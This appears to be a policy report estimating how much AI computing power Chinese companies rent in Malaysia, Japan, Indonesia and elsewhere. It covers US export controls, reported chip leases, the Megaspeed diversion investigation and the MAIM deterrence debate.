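# Chinese AI compute in Southeast Asian and other third-country data centers

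## Why does it matter where the AI chips used by Chinese companies are?

In early 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was planning to develop AI models on about 36,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The US government does not let Nvidia sell these US-designed chips to China. Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, would own and operate them.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, put the cluster's likely cost at more than $2.5 billion. Tom's Hardware reported Nvidia's view that ByteDance could legally use such a cluster if its builders complied with US export controls. The cluster was only planned, but Chinese companies already worked in much the same way. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Tan (2026) concluded that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast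 Asia. Other Chinese companies use chips in Japan and Indonesia, and most of them rent the chips.

When a Chinese company rents chips abroad, the company, its engineers and its models are Chinese, but the machines are on another state's territory and subject to that state's law. Their location therefore affects who can switch them off. It also affects whose territory an attacker would have to strike to destroy them, a question that follows directly from a much-discussed proposal for keeping the peace between AI powers.

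"Compute" is the computing power of AI chips. In this report, "overseas compute" means AI chips located outside mainland China and Hong Kong and used by companies headquartered in China, whoever owns the chips.

### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor that does vast numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, and these make up most of the computation in a modern AI model. A training cluster is a group of these chips, often tens of thousands, connected by a network fast enough for them all to work on one calculation. The Malaysian plan, for instance, involved 500 racks of 72 chips each, or 36,000 chips.

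Training is the process that produces a model. The model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. Over weeks or months, the chips process huge quantities of text or other data in batches, calculating after each batch how to change every number so that the model's predictions improve a little. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers prefer to have them in one place.

Running the finished model is called inference. Each time a user asks a question or an AI agent takes a step, a fairly small group of chips computes the result. Different groups can handle different users without exchanging data, so a company can spread inference over many sites and countries. ByteDance intended to use its chips outside China both for research and development and to meet growing demand from customers around the world.

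Fine-tuning falls between the two. A developer adjusts an existing model for a particular purpose at a small fraction of the original cost. Tan gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200s in the Malaysian plan) through a data center in Indonesia. Tan judges that this is enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That is reasonable for the largest training runs, but an efficient developer can do more with that many chips than Tan suggests. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which are weaker than any Blackwell chip.

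A developer's chips limit what it can train, because the amount of arithmetic in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the time they run. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the compute behind a frontier training run has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, a frontier run becomes nearly 18 times as large in two years (4.2 × 4.2), so a developer that once needed three months for a frontier run would need more than four years on the same chips. Better algorithms make up part of the difference by reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, but competitors with more chips can use them too.

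DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, most recently, according to McGuire, in the December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model. McGuire thinks China matches or leads the United States in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity. If that is right, extra chips would help a Chinese lab more than extra amounts of almost anything else.

### Counting chips

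AI chips differ so much in speed that analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. A B200 is 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast as an H100, depending on the version, so the 36,000 B200s in the Malaysian plan equal 83,000 to 90,000 H100e. The Malaysian cluster would have had about 30 percent of the computing power of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the largest AI data center at the end of 2025. Colossus held the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s.

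US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is working on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Regulators can add up the TPP of all the chips in a building. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the US rule of November 2026 requires a license for data centers that serve Chinese companies above a threshold of 12 million in aggregate TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s. The cluster in the Malaysian plan would exceed that threshold more than a hundredfold.

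Both units measure a chip's peak performance, and real performance can be much lower. The rated performance of Huawei's Ascend 910C is close to the H100's, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed only 60 percent as well. A count in H100e will therefore tend to overstate the performance of Chinese-made chips relative to the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Why advanced chips are scarce in China

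In October 2022 the US government banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, reinforced the ban a year later. It described the aim as restricting China's ability to buy or make advanced chips.

Manufacturing has been the harder problem for China. The controls prevent Chinese designers from having advanced AI chips made at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's, so legal production has to happen in Chinese factories. SMIC owns the most advanced of these, but McGuire's assessment is that without foreign equipment it remains stuck at the 7-nanometer generation, which Nvidia last used for the A100. A shortage of memory also limits production. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million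 AI processor dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it lacked the high-bandwidth memory they need. Nvidia expected to make four to five million chips that year, and its best were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best.

McGuire wants the controls to stay, which could bias his analysis, but he uses assumptions that favor Huawei where he can. Even if Huawei's 2025 output were double the highest public estimate, it would produce about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia that year and 2 percent in 2027. The research group Epoch AI has since reached similar results. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's own AI data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's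 largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that about 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. That figure is very uncertain, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

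Washington has loosened the ban somewhat. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case whether exporters can sell chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as the H200, to China. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in one year would give China more compute than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. Beijing's response was lukewarm, according to Tan, and it has pushed Chinese technology companies toward domestic chips, so some of the scarcity is China's own choice. The relaxation explicitly excludes the Blackwell generation, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*.

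This makes a data center in Malaysia attractive. Chinese companies could not own Blackwell chips there either, but until the November 2026 rule they could generally rent them. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters investigation, found that one Singapore firm had recorded US$13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, some with an Alibaba subsidiary.

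### Why anyone discusses force

Export controls slow a rival down, but some strategists have asked what a state would do if it believed that was no longer enough. The best-known answer is *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one state alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, it might gain a lasting advantage over every other state or might lose control of the AI. Its rivals would find both prospects intolerable, and they could act before either happened, because an AI project is fairly easy to disrupt. They could start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centers. Every government can foresee this,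 so none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They offer it partly as a description, because they think the great powers are already in this position, whether or not they have noticed.

Other accounts of the proposal describe the same range of threats. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists cyberattacks on "foreign AI data centers" and physical strikes on the compute and energy infrastructure that frontier training needs. The philosophical paper *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the same steps, followed by further military escalation, and warns that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if only the threat of missiles remained.

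An attack of this kind would be preventive, because it would aim to stop a rival from gaining a capability later, even though the rival is not about to attack. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 is the textbook example. Lawyers usually reserve the word "preemptive" for a strike against an armed attack that is about to come, but it is used more loosely in the AI debate. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, describes how states "preemptively sabotage" projects that they see as imminent threats to their survival, although the imminent threat in that case is a machine and not an armed attack.

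MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence, its model, in a way that makes the location of chips important. Nuclear deterrence works by punishment. An attacker knows that its own cities would be destroyed, and the defender can carry out that threat without destroying every enemy missile. MAIM works mainly by denial, the threat of making a rival's AI project fail. That threat is credible only to the extent that the state making it can reach the compute on which the project could run. If the developer can continue with chips elsewhere, an attack only delays the project, and the threat of one should deter the developer's government less.

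Plans to stop a rival state's AI development by attacking its data centers are usually based on the assumption that those data centers are on the rival's own territory, as the Osirak reactor was in Iraq. The phrase "foreign AI data centers" would cover a building in Malaysia as well as one in Inner Mongolia, but the reasoning involves only the state racing to develop AI and the state trying to stop it. It leaves out third countries, such as Malaysia, that host the data centers.

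### Two kinds of attack

A state that was considering force against China's AI effort would therefore have a choice to make about borders.

An attacker could confine its attacks to China, leaving overseas compute intact. How much this would matter depends on how much compute is overseas. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a fifth of the compute available to Chinese companies were abroad and that an attack destroyed nine tenths of the rest. The companies would still have 28 percent of their original compute, with 20 points abroad and 8 at home. For training, the overall share may matter less than the size of the largest surviving cluster, and one site on the scale of the Malaysian plan would be a serious asset to any lab. Overseas compute would matter even more because Chinese factories could replace lost chips only slowly. This assumes that the owners and host governments would keep serving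 Chinese customers after a war began, which is far from certain.

Alternatively, the attacks could extend to the third countries where the chips are. This would deny Chinese companies more computing power, but it would mean striking a country that was not involved in the conflict and destroying property that belongs, in a case like Aolani's, to a non-Chinese company. The data center might also be running other customers' work. Some host countries are US treaty allies, such as Japan, where Tencent has rented Nvidia chips. The US government would also have less need for force in these countries than in China, since it could threaten a Malaysian or Japanese operator's chip supply or ask the host government to cut off the Chinese customer.

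## How do Chinese companies use AI chips abroad, and in which countries?

Chinese companies usually own very little of what they use abroad. One company may own the data center building, with its power and cooling, another may own the servers that contain the chips, and a third may hold the contract with the developer who uses them. The three companies may come from three different countries, and any of them could interrupt the developer's work.

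### Who owns the building, the servers and the contract

Most often, a Chinese company rents a whole cluster from a foreign operator, which runs the data center or the servers in it. Chinese companies typically lease data centers that non-Chinese firms own and run, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a November 2025 Financial Times story carried by The Irish Times. The operator buys and maintains the hardware, and the customer's engineers use the chips remotely over a network. ByteDance has this kind of arrangement with Aolani Cloud.

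A Chinese company can also rent from a US cloud provider with data centers in the region, as ByteDance does from Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. The research firm SemiAnalysis identified ByteDance in 2025 as the main customer behind Oracle's expansion there, though how many chips ByteDance uses is unclear. For ByteDance's engineers, Oracle's service is much the same as Aolani's. The US government has more influence over Oracle's, because it can give orders directly to an American company wherever its servers are.

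Colocation means renting space, power and cooling for one's own servers. Industry experts told Asia Times in early 2026 that Chinese firms could access high-end Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia either by buying computing power or by installing their own server cabinets. Colocation with the best chips is legally difficult because, since 2023, US rules have required a license to supply advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, even when the chips are going to a third country. A Chinese company that wants to use Blackwell chips in a rented hall therefore needs someone else to own the servers.

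The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Singapore cloud company called Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center of the Malaysian group YTL, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026, The Business Times). Malaysia's trade ministry said that Speedmatrix imports its own servers and AI chips and uses them in rented data centers, according to *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026, The Business Times).

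Chinese companies also own some of the data centers, at least in part. GDS, a large Chinese data center company, set up a Singapore subsidiary in 2022 to build abroad. It has since raised money from other investors and changed its name to DayOne, and GDS still owns 25 percent. Asia Times lists DayOne sites in Singapore, Johor, the Indonesian island of Batam, Bangkok, Hong Kong, Tokyo and Finland. Caixin Global's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and facility operators expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

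Ownership of a data center does not reliably indicate who uses its chips. DayOne can rent halls to American customers, and a Chinese developer may be working in a building that a Malaysian utility group owns. Because of the license requirement, a Chinese-owned site needs a foreign tenant to bring in Blackwell chips.

### One deal from purchase to finished model

The Aolani plan is the best documented of the large leases. Aolani was set up in late 2023 under a Cayman Islands holding structure. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, which summarizes the Wall Street Journal's reporting, says that Aolani has leased servers with H100 chips to ByteDance since February 2025. When the larger plan became public in March 2026, Aolani was running about $100 million worth of hardware, and the new cluster would cost 25 times as much.

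Nvidia must first approve the buyer. It told Tom's Hardware that its field operations, finance and compliance teams clear every cloud partner before the partner can receive Nvidia products, directly or through a server maker. Aolani is a top-tier Nvidia cloud partner with priority access to new chips. This commercial status does not replace a US export license, but exports of these chips to Malaysia did not normally need one at the time. ByteDance's role as the eventual user did not block the sale because the company was not on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist.

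Aolani would buy the servers from Aivres, which builds them around Nvidia chips, then import them into Malaysia and install them. It is unclear who would pay for this. Cloud companies of Aolani's size often borrow against a long lease with a large customer. If Aolani did the same, the project would depend on ByteDance's promise to pay rent. Initial payments had reportedly been made by March.

ByteDance's engineers would then log in from wherever they work. They would load training data and software onto the cluster, start a run, watch its progress and save copies of the model at intervals, so that they would lose hours of work rather than weeks if hardware failed. Aolani's staff would replace broken parts and keep the power on, without needing to know what ByteDance was training.

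The last and easiest step is moving the trained model to China. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a single hard drive and would take a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of GDS, told Asia Times that US rules stop the chips from entering China but don't stop data from leaving or the trained model from coming back. The developer can then run the model on whatever chips it has in China, and the Financial Times found that Chinese companies increasingly use domestic ones.

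The larger cluster was still conditional in March 2026, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. The November 2026 rule has since changed the legal position the plan relied on.

### The reported deals

The best-known arrangements differ a good deal in size and in how far they had advanced when journalists described them.

| Customer and supplier | Place | Chips | Value | Status when reported |
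|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | about 36,000 B200s | over $2.5 billion, hardware | planned, March 2026 |
| ByteDance, Aolani Cloud (earlier lease) | Malaysia | H100s, number unclear | no more than about $100 million, hardware | leased since February 2025 |
| ByteDance, Oracle | Johor, Malaysia | unclear | unclear | in use and expanding, 2025 |
| ByteDance, supplier unclear | Indonesia | over 7,000 B200s | unclear | under consideration, March 2026 |
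| Tencent, Datasection | Japan | about 15,000 B200s | $1.2 billion, rental contract | contracted, December 2025 |
| INF Tech, Indosat | Indonesia | about 2,300 Blackwell chips | about $100 million, hardware | installed, late 2025 |
| Unnamed Chinese company | Malaysia | about 300 servers | unclear | rented for training, March 2025 |

The largest figure, 36,000 chips, comes from a plan. The column's total therefore overstates the number of chips Chinese companies were using at the time, even though the list surely omits deals that newspapers never reported.

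Tencent's contract, for 15,000 Nvidia B200s, is the largest for which a foreign operator had already committed the chips. They provide roughly as much computing power as 34,500 to 37,500 H100s. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent had access to them through Datasection, a Japanese company that had recently moved from marketing services into AI data centers. The deal also shows that Chinese companies' use of chips abroad extends beyond countries where US officials worry about smuggling. Japan has its own export controls, yet a Chinese company could rent some of Nvidia's best chips there.

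INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up in Tan's Carnegie analysis, got access to chips through a longer chain. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Aivres, the supplier in the Aolani plan, had sold 32 racks to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat, which installed them for INF Tech to use. The Journal also reported that Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US blacklist, owned part of Aivres. Every sale in the chain could be legal because INF Tech bought a service rather than chips.

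The Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data. According to Asia Times' summary, they rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data center to process it. If these were standard eight-chip servers, the engineers had around 2,400 chips, a number similar to INF Tech's. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) reports that they planned to take the resulting models back to China.

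Carrying the drives made sense because training data can be far larger than the model it produces. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, sending a petabyte (a thousand terabytes) of data would take about three months, while sending a trillion-parameter model home would take about two hours. According to the Journal, the engineers had apparently broken no law. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had breached domestic rules, but that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law at that time.

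### Which developers train abroad

Two anonymous sources with direct knowledge told the Financial Times in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest large language models in Southeast Asia. They said offshore training had risen steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Neither company responded to the newspaper's request for comment. Tan's Carnegie analysis reaches a more cautious conclusion that is consistent with the sources' account.

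Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, also appears to depend on foreign chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) links to a November 2026 report, based on unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases would grow from about six months to twelve or more if it lost all access to overseas compute. The report is useful because it gives a rough estimate of how much a developer much smaller than Alibaba or ByteDance depends on that access.

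DeepSeek was the exception in the Financial Times's account. People familiar with the company said it trained in China, on a large cluster of Nvidia chips it had built up before the US bans took effect. Huawei had a team of engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters in Hangzhou to help it adapt to Chinese chips. But one US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had sought access to data centers in Southeast Asia, and another said in February 2026 that it had trained its newest model on Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia. If the second claim is right, DeepSeek trained that model in China, but on chips that nobody could legally have sold it there.

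No major Chinese developer does all its AI work abroad. The Financial Times's sources said Chinese law stops companies from moving private data out of the country, so adapting a model to a Chinese bank's or hospital's records has to happen in China. Much of the inference for Chinese users also runs there. The data centers abroad also serve foreign customers of Alibaba's and ByteDance's cloud businesses. A chip running inference for an Indonesian retailer contributes little to China's frontier research unless its user reassigns it.

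### Why Johor grew

Johor owes much of its data center growth to Singapore. Singapore has excellent undersea cables and a large financial industry, but very little spare land or electricity, and its government allowed almost no new data centers between 2019 and 2022. Land and power were cheaper and more plentiful on the Malaysian side of the strait, about a kilometer away at the narrowest point, so companies could build there and still be near Singapore's network. *Malaysia's Data Center Boom*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, also credits a government friendly to investors, and names ByteDance and Microsoft among the companies spending billions of dollars there.

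Some of the demand for data centers moved from Hong Kong to Southeast Asia. Doug Adams, who runs the data center business of the Japanese company NTT, told Asia Times that most customers in the region would now choose Singapore and its neighbors over Hong Kong. New undersea cables have been routed away from Hong Kong because of US security objections, and several leading American AI services are not officially available to consumers there.

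Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The pace was still rising in 2026. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of the year, or 123.5 billion ringgit across 86 projects, according to Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026).

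Of the 117 data centers that the Malaysian government counts as approved, only 55 were operating in November 2026. The 117 have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, more than all of Peninsular Malaysia used at its peak in 2024. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators sign up for far more electricity than they need, to lock in the price, and that they may reserve half of the capacity for Chinese customers. The former manager also thought that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the new US rules. This is one anonymous estimate, but it is consistent with the gap between approved and operating sites.

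Chinese AI developers are also only part of Johor's market. The state hosts American cloud companies, and some servers there run social media and online shops. The number of Malaysian data centers, or even of those with Chinese customers, is therefore a poor measure of how many advanced chips Chinese developers can use for training.

### Other host countries

The evidence for other countries is thinner. Singapore matters more as a base for companies than as a location for data centers. Megaspeed and DayOne have their headquarters there, and about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year to January 2026 came from Singapore. Nvidia has explained that customers use Singapore to centralize invoices while the products almost always ship elsewhere, so the revenue figure cannot be used to estimate how many chips are in Singapore, let alone how many are in Chinese use.

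Indonesia has one installed cluster with a known Chinese user, INF Tech. A possible ByteDance cluster there, with more than 7,000 B200s, would be three times as large. In Thailand, Chinese investment is better documented than Chinese use of specific chips. TikTok announced in 2025 that it would spend $8.8 billion on data centers there over five years, mostly to host its own service, according to the public plans.

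Brazil resembles Thailand in this respect. TikTok is the intended user of a data center project in the state of Ceará, with planned investment of more than 200 billion reais ($38 billion). There is little sign so far that Chinese developers train frontier models in Brazil, but US officials evidently see a risk. The Korean report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) lists Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand as the five countries to which the November 2026 rule applies stricter licensing.

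The Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were expanding their access to data centers in the Middle East, but it did not name a cluster or give a number of chips. The US government has attached security conditions to its approvals of large chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which probably makes it harder for Chinese developers to rent the newest chips there than it was in Malaysia.

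Chinese-made chips would avoid some of these difficulties, since a Chinese company could own them abroad without buying from Nvidia. For now, though, Chinese companies' overseas compute consists almost entirely of US-designed chips, and evidence that Chinese chips are used at scale outside China is weak. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but the ministry withdrew the statement the next day. Huawei's reported sales efforts in the Gulf and Thailand that year involved a few thousand chips at most. Huawei cannot make enough chips for its customers in China, and Chinese developers have little reason to ship scarce Ascends to Johor when its main attraction is access to Nvidia chips.

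### The Megaspeed case

Leasing adds to overseas compute only if the chips stay where the operator installs them. The investigations of Megaspeed concern whether some of its chips were later sent to China.

Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia approved the company within four days of its creation, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg reporting carried by Free Malaysia Today (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) puts Megaspeed's purchases at more than $4.8 billion over two years. At the price per chip in the Aolani plan, that would buy about 70,000 B200s. Reuters found contracts worth much more, US$13.3 billion, but a contract may never lead to a delivery, and a purchase and a lease can cover the same servers.

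The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. In a joint statement on November 16, 2026, the two departments promised to act against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

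Singapore's police and customs began their own inquiry in February 2025. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), they suspected false declarations about server purchases, an offense under Singapore law. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence of an offense by Alice Huang, but judged that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. Singapore warned her and barred her from returning.

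That conclusion does not establish that the chips stayed in Malaysia. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police were investigating whether anyone had lied to suppliers or officials, not whether anyone had broken US rules. The police also lacked information. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) reports that Singapore asked in 2025 for information on Supermicro, a US server maker, and has received little. The inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people continues.

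The case became world news when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. Several media outlets reported that he had had a relationship with a senior Megaspeed executive, whom they identified as Alice Huang. Neither Singapore nor the United States has confirmed an intelligence operation, and Singapore did not investigate her for espionage.

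Megaspeed says it takes its export control duties extremely seriously and has cooperated with US inspections. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census by serial number would be a good test because it would show whether each server is where Megaspeed says it is. Malaysia's trade ministry, which denies ever clearing the company, is working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). In late November, the US blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, citing a significant risk that they would divert advanced hardware.

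A few days later, Bloomberg reported that loan filings placed banned Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. One Chinese firm, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged equipment for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). A serial number in the filings identified part of that equipment as a GB300 rack, which has 72 Blackwell chips. A second firm, Shanghai Kezhan, had described a server with Blackwell chips at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. A full rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and Jensen Huang had once claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle.

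The filings are strong evidence that restricted chips reached Shanghai, but weaker evidence about who sent them. According to Stan's *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (2026), Shuoyao describes its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026) reports that Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that assembled the servers, traced their serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. By then, Nvidia had not sold to Megaspeed for several months. Either another buyer was involved or Megaspeed could still get hardware through third parties, and the public evidence does not show which.

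Besides Megaspeed, another suspected route involves server purchases for which Singapore has charged four people and four companies, most recently with fraud and money laundering, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026). Servers in an earlier stage of that investigation had also gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and the government said in 2025 that it did not know their final destination. Any of these servers that reached China count toward the smuggled stock there. Listing them in Malaysia because the customs record ends there would overstate overseas compute and understate compute in China.

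## How much of the computing power available to Chinese AI companies is outside China?

Probably about a third of the computing power available to Chinese AI companies is outside China, although a quarter or a half would also fit the evidence. No company or government publishes the figure. Most public estimates date from spring 2026, and their overseas figures rely heavily on news reports about a few large leases.

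### A count by source

The most complete public count is in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The analyst Aqib Zakaria added up legally imported chips, smuggled chips, chips from Chinese designers, and chips abroad that Chinese companies can use remotely.

| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
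|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The chips in the first three rows are in China and total about 1,816,000 H100e. Adding the 1,026,000 H100e of remote chips gives 2,842,000, so the overseas share is 36 percent. With the other figures unchanged, the share would be 25 percent at the bottom of Zakaria's range for remote chips and 50 percent at the top.

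The evidence is much better for some rows than for others. Nvidia and AMD are public companies, so analysts can estimate legal imports fairly closely from their filings. Nearly half of that row comes from Nvidia's weaker H20 chips. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, with the combined peak speed of 224,000 H100s. The figure for Chinese designers also comes largely from company reports, and Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of it.

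Smugglers don't publish accounts, so Zakaria had to estimate the number of smuggled chips. For 2024, he used an estimate of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and counted each chip as roughly one H100. For 2025, he ran a simulation that initially gave a median of 240,000 H100e. The median rose 30 percent, to 312,000, after news broke of a single case, a multibillion-dollar scheme to divert servers made by the US company Supermicro.

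Zakaria calls remote access the "mother of all uncertainties". He gave each known or suspected project abroad a range of plausible sizes, then ran a simulation that repeatedly picked a random value from each range and added them up. The median total was 1,026,000 H100e. The range for INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia is narrow because its chip count is public. ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor is the largest source of uncertainty. For American, European and other Asian data centers, Zakaria relied on tender documents and other reports, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered deals. Simulation is a sensible way to combine guesses, but the total still depends on how accurate those guesses are.

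Zakaria's million includes chips in the United States as well as in third countries, though projects in Southeast Asia contribute the most. The share in countries that might stay neutral in a conflict is therefore somewhat below 36 percent, but he gives no breakdown to show how far below.

### How high or low the overseas figure could be

A month later, Cassia King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to set outer limits on the amount that Chinese companies rent, putting it between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The range is so wide because the two limits count different things.

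For the upper bound, King worked out how much compute anyone could rent. Chipmakers sold about 20 million H100e between 2022 and the end of 2025. Subtracting chips sold to China and those owned by companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. American frontier labs use about 5 million of those, which leaves 11 million, and King reaches 9 million after sorting through a residual group of smaller buyers. Chinese companies could reach this bound only by renting every available chip in the world, which would put 83 percent of their compute overseas. The bound is mainly useful for showing that the supply of rentable chips is not what limits them.

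The lower bound is the compute that Chinese companies rent, according to journalists and company statements. King thinks the true figure is probably near this bound if the reports are accurate. With 670,000 H100 equivalents abroad and Zakaria's figures for chips in China, the overseas share would be 27 percent.

Zakaria's median is about one and a half times King's lower bound, and his multiplier for undiscovered deals may explain much of the gap. There is little evidence to base such a multiplier on. Renting chips abroad was generally legal, so deals that journalists missed left no court records. Researchers studying smuggling can at least use indictments and compare detection rates with those for other crimes. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served companies headquartered in China, and none would tell him. He thinks the least understood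 part is the neoclouds, smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. He had heard many stories of Chinese customers repeatedly asking them for access, but not how many of these companies agreed.

One cluster has a large effect on all these numbers. SemiAnalysis reportedly expected the largest cluster in Southeast Asia that ByteDance shares with Oracle to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents in the summer of 2026. The B300, a later Blackwell chip, has 2.3 to 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so the cluster would equal 575,000 to 625,000 H100e. That is more than half of Zakaria's median for all overseas compute and nearly all of King's lower bound. An error of 300,000 H100e in this figure would move the overseas share from 36 percent to either 29 or 42 percent. Such an error is easy to make, because the figure was a forecast and Oracle can rent part of the cluster to other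 customers.

### A check based on demand

In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino instead estimated the total from how many chips China's AI companies would need for the work they do. The two analysts did not compare results until they had finished, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e.

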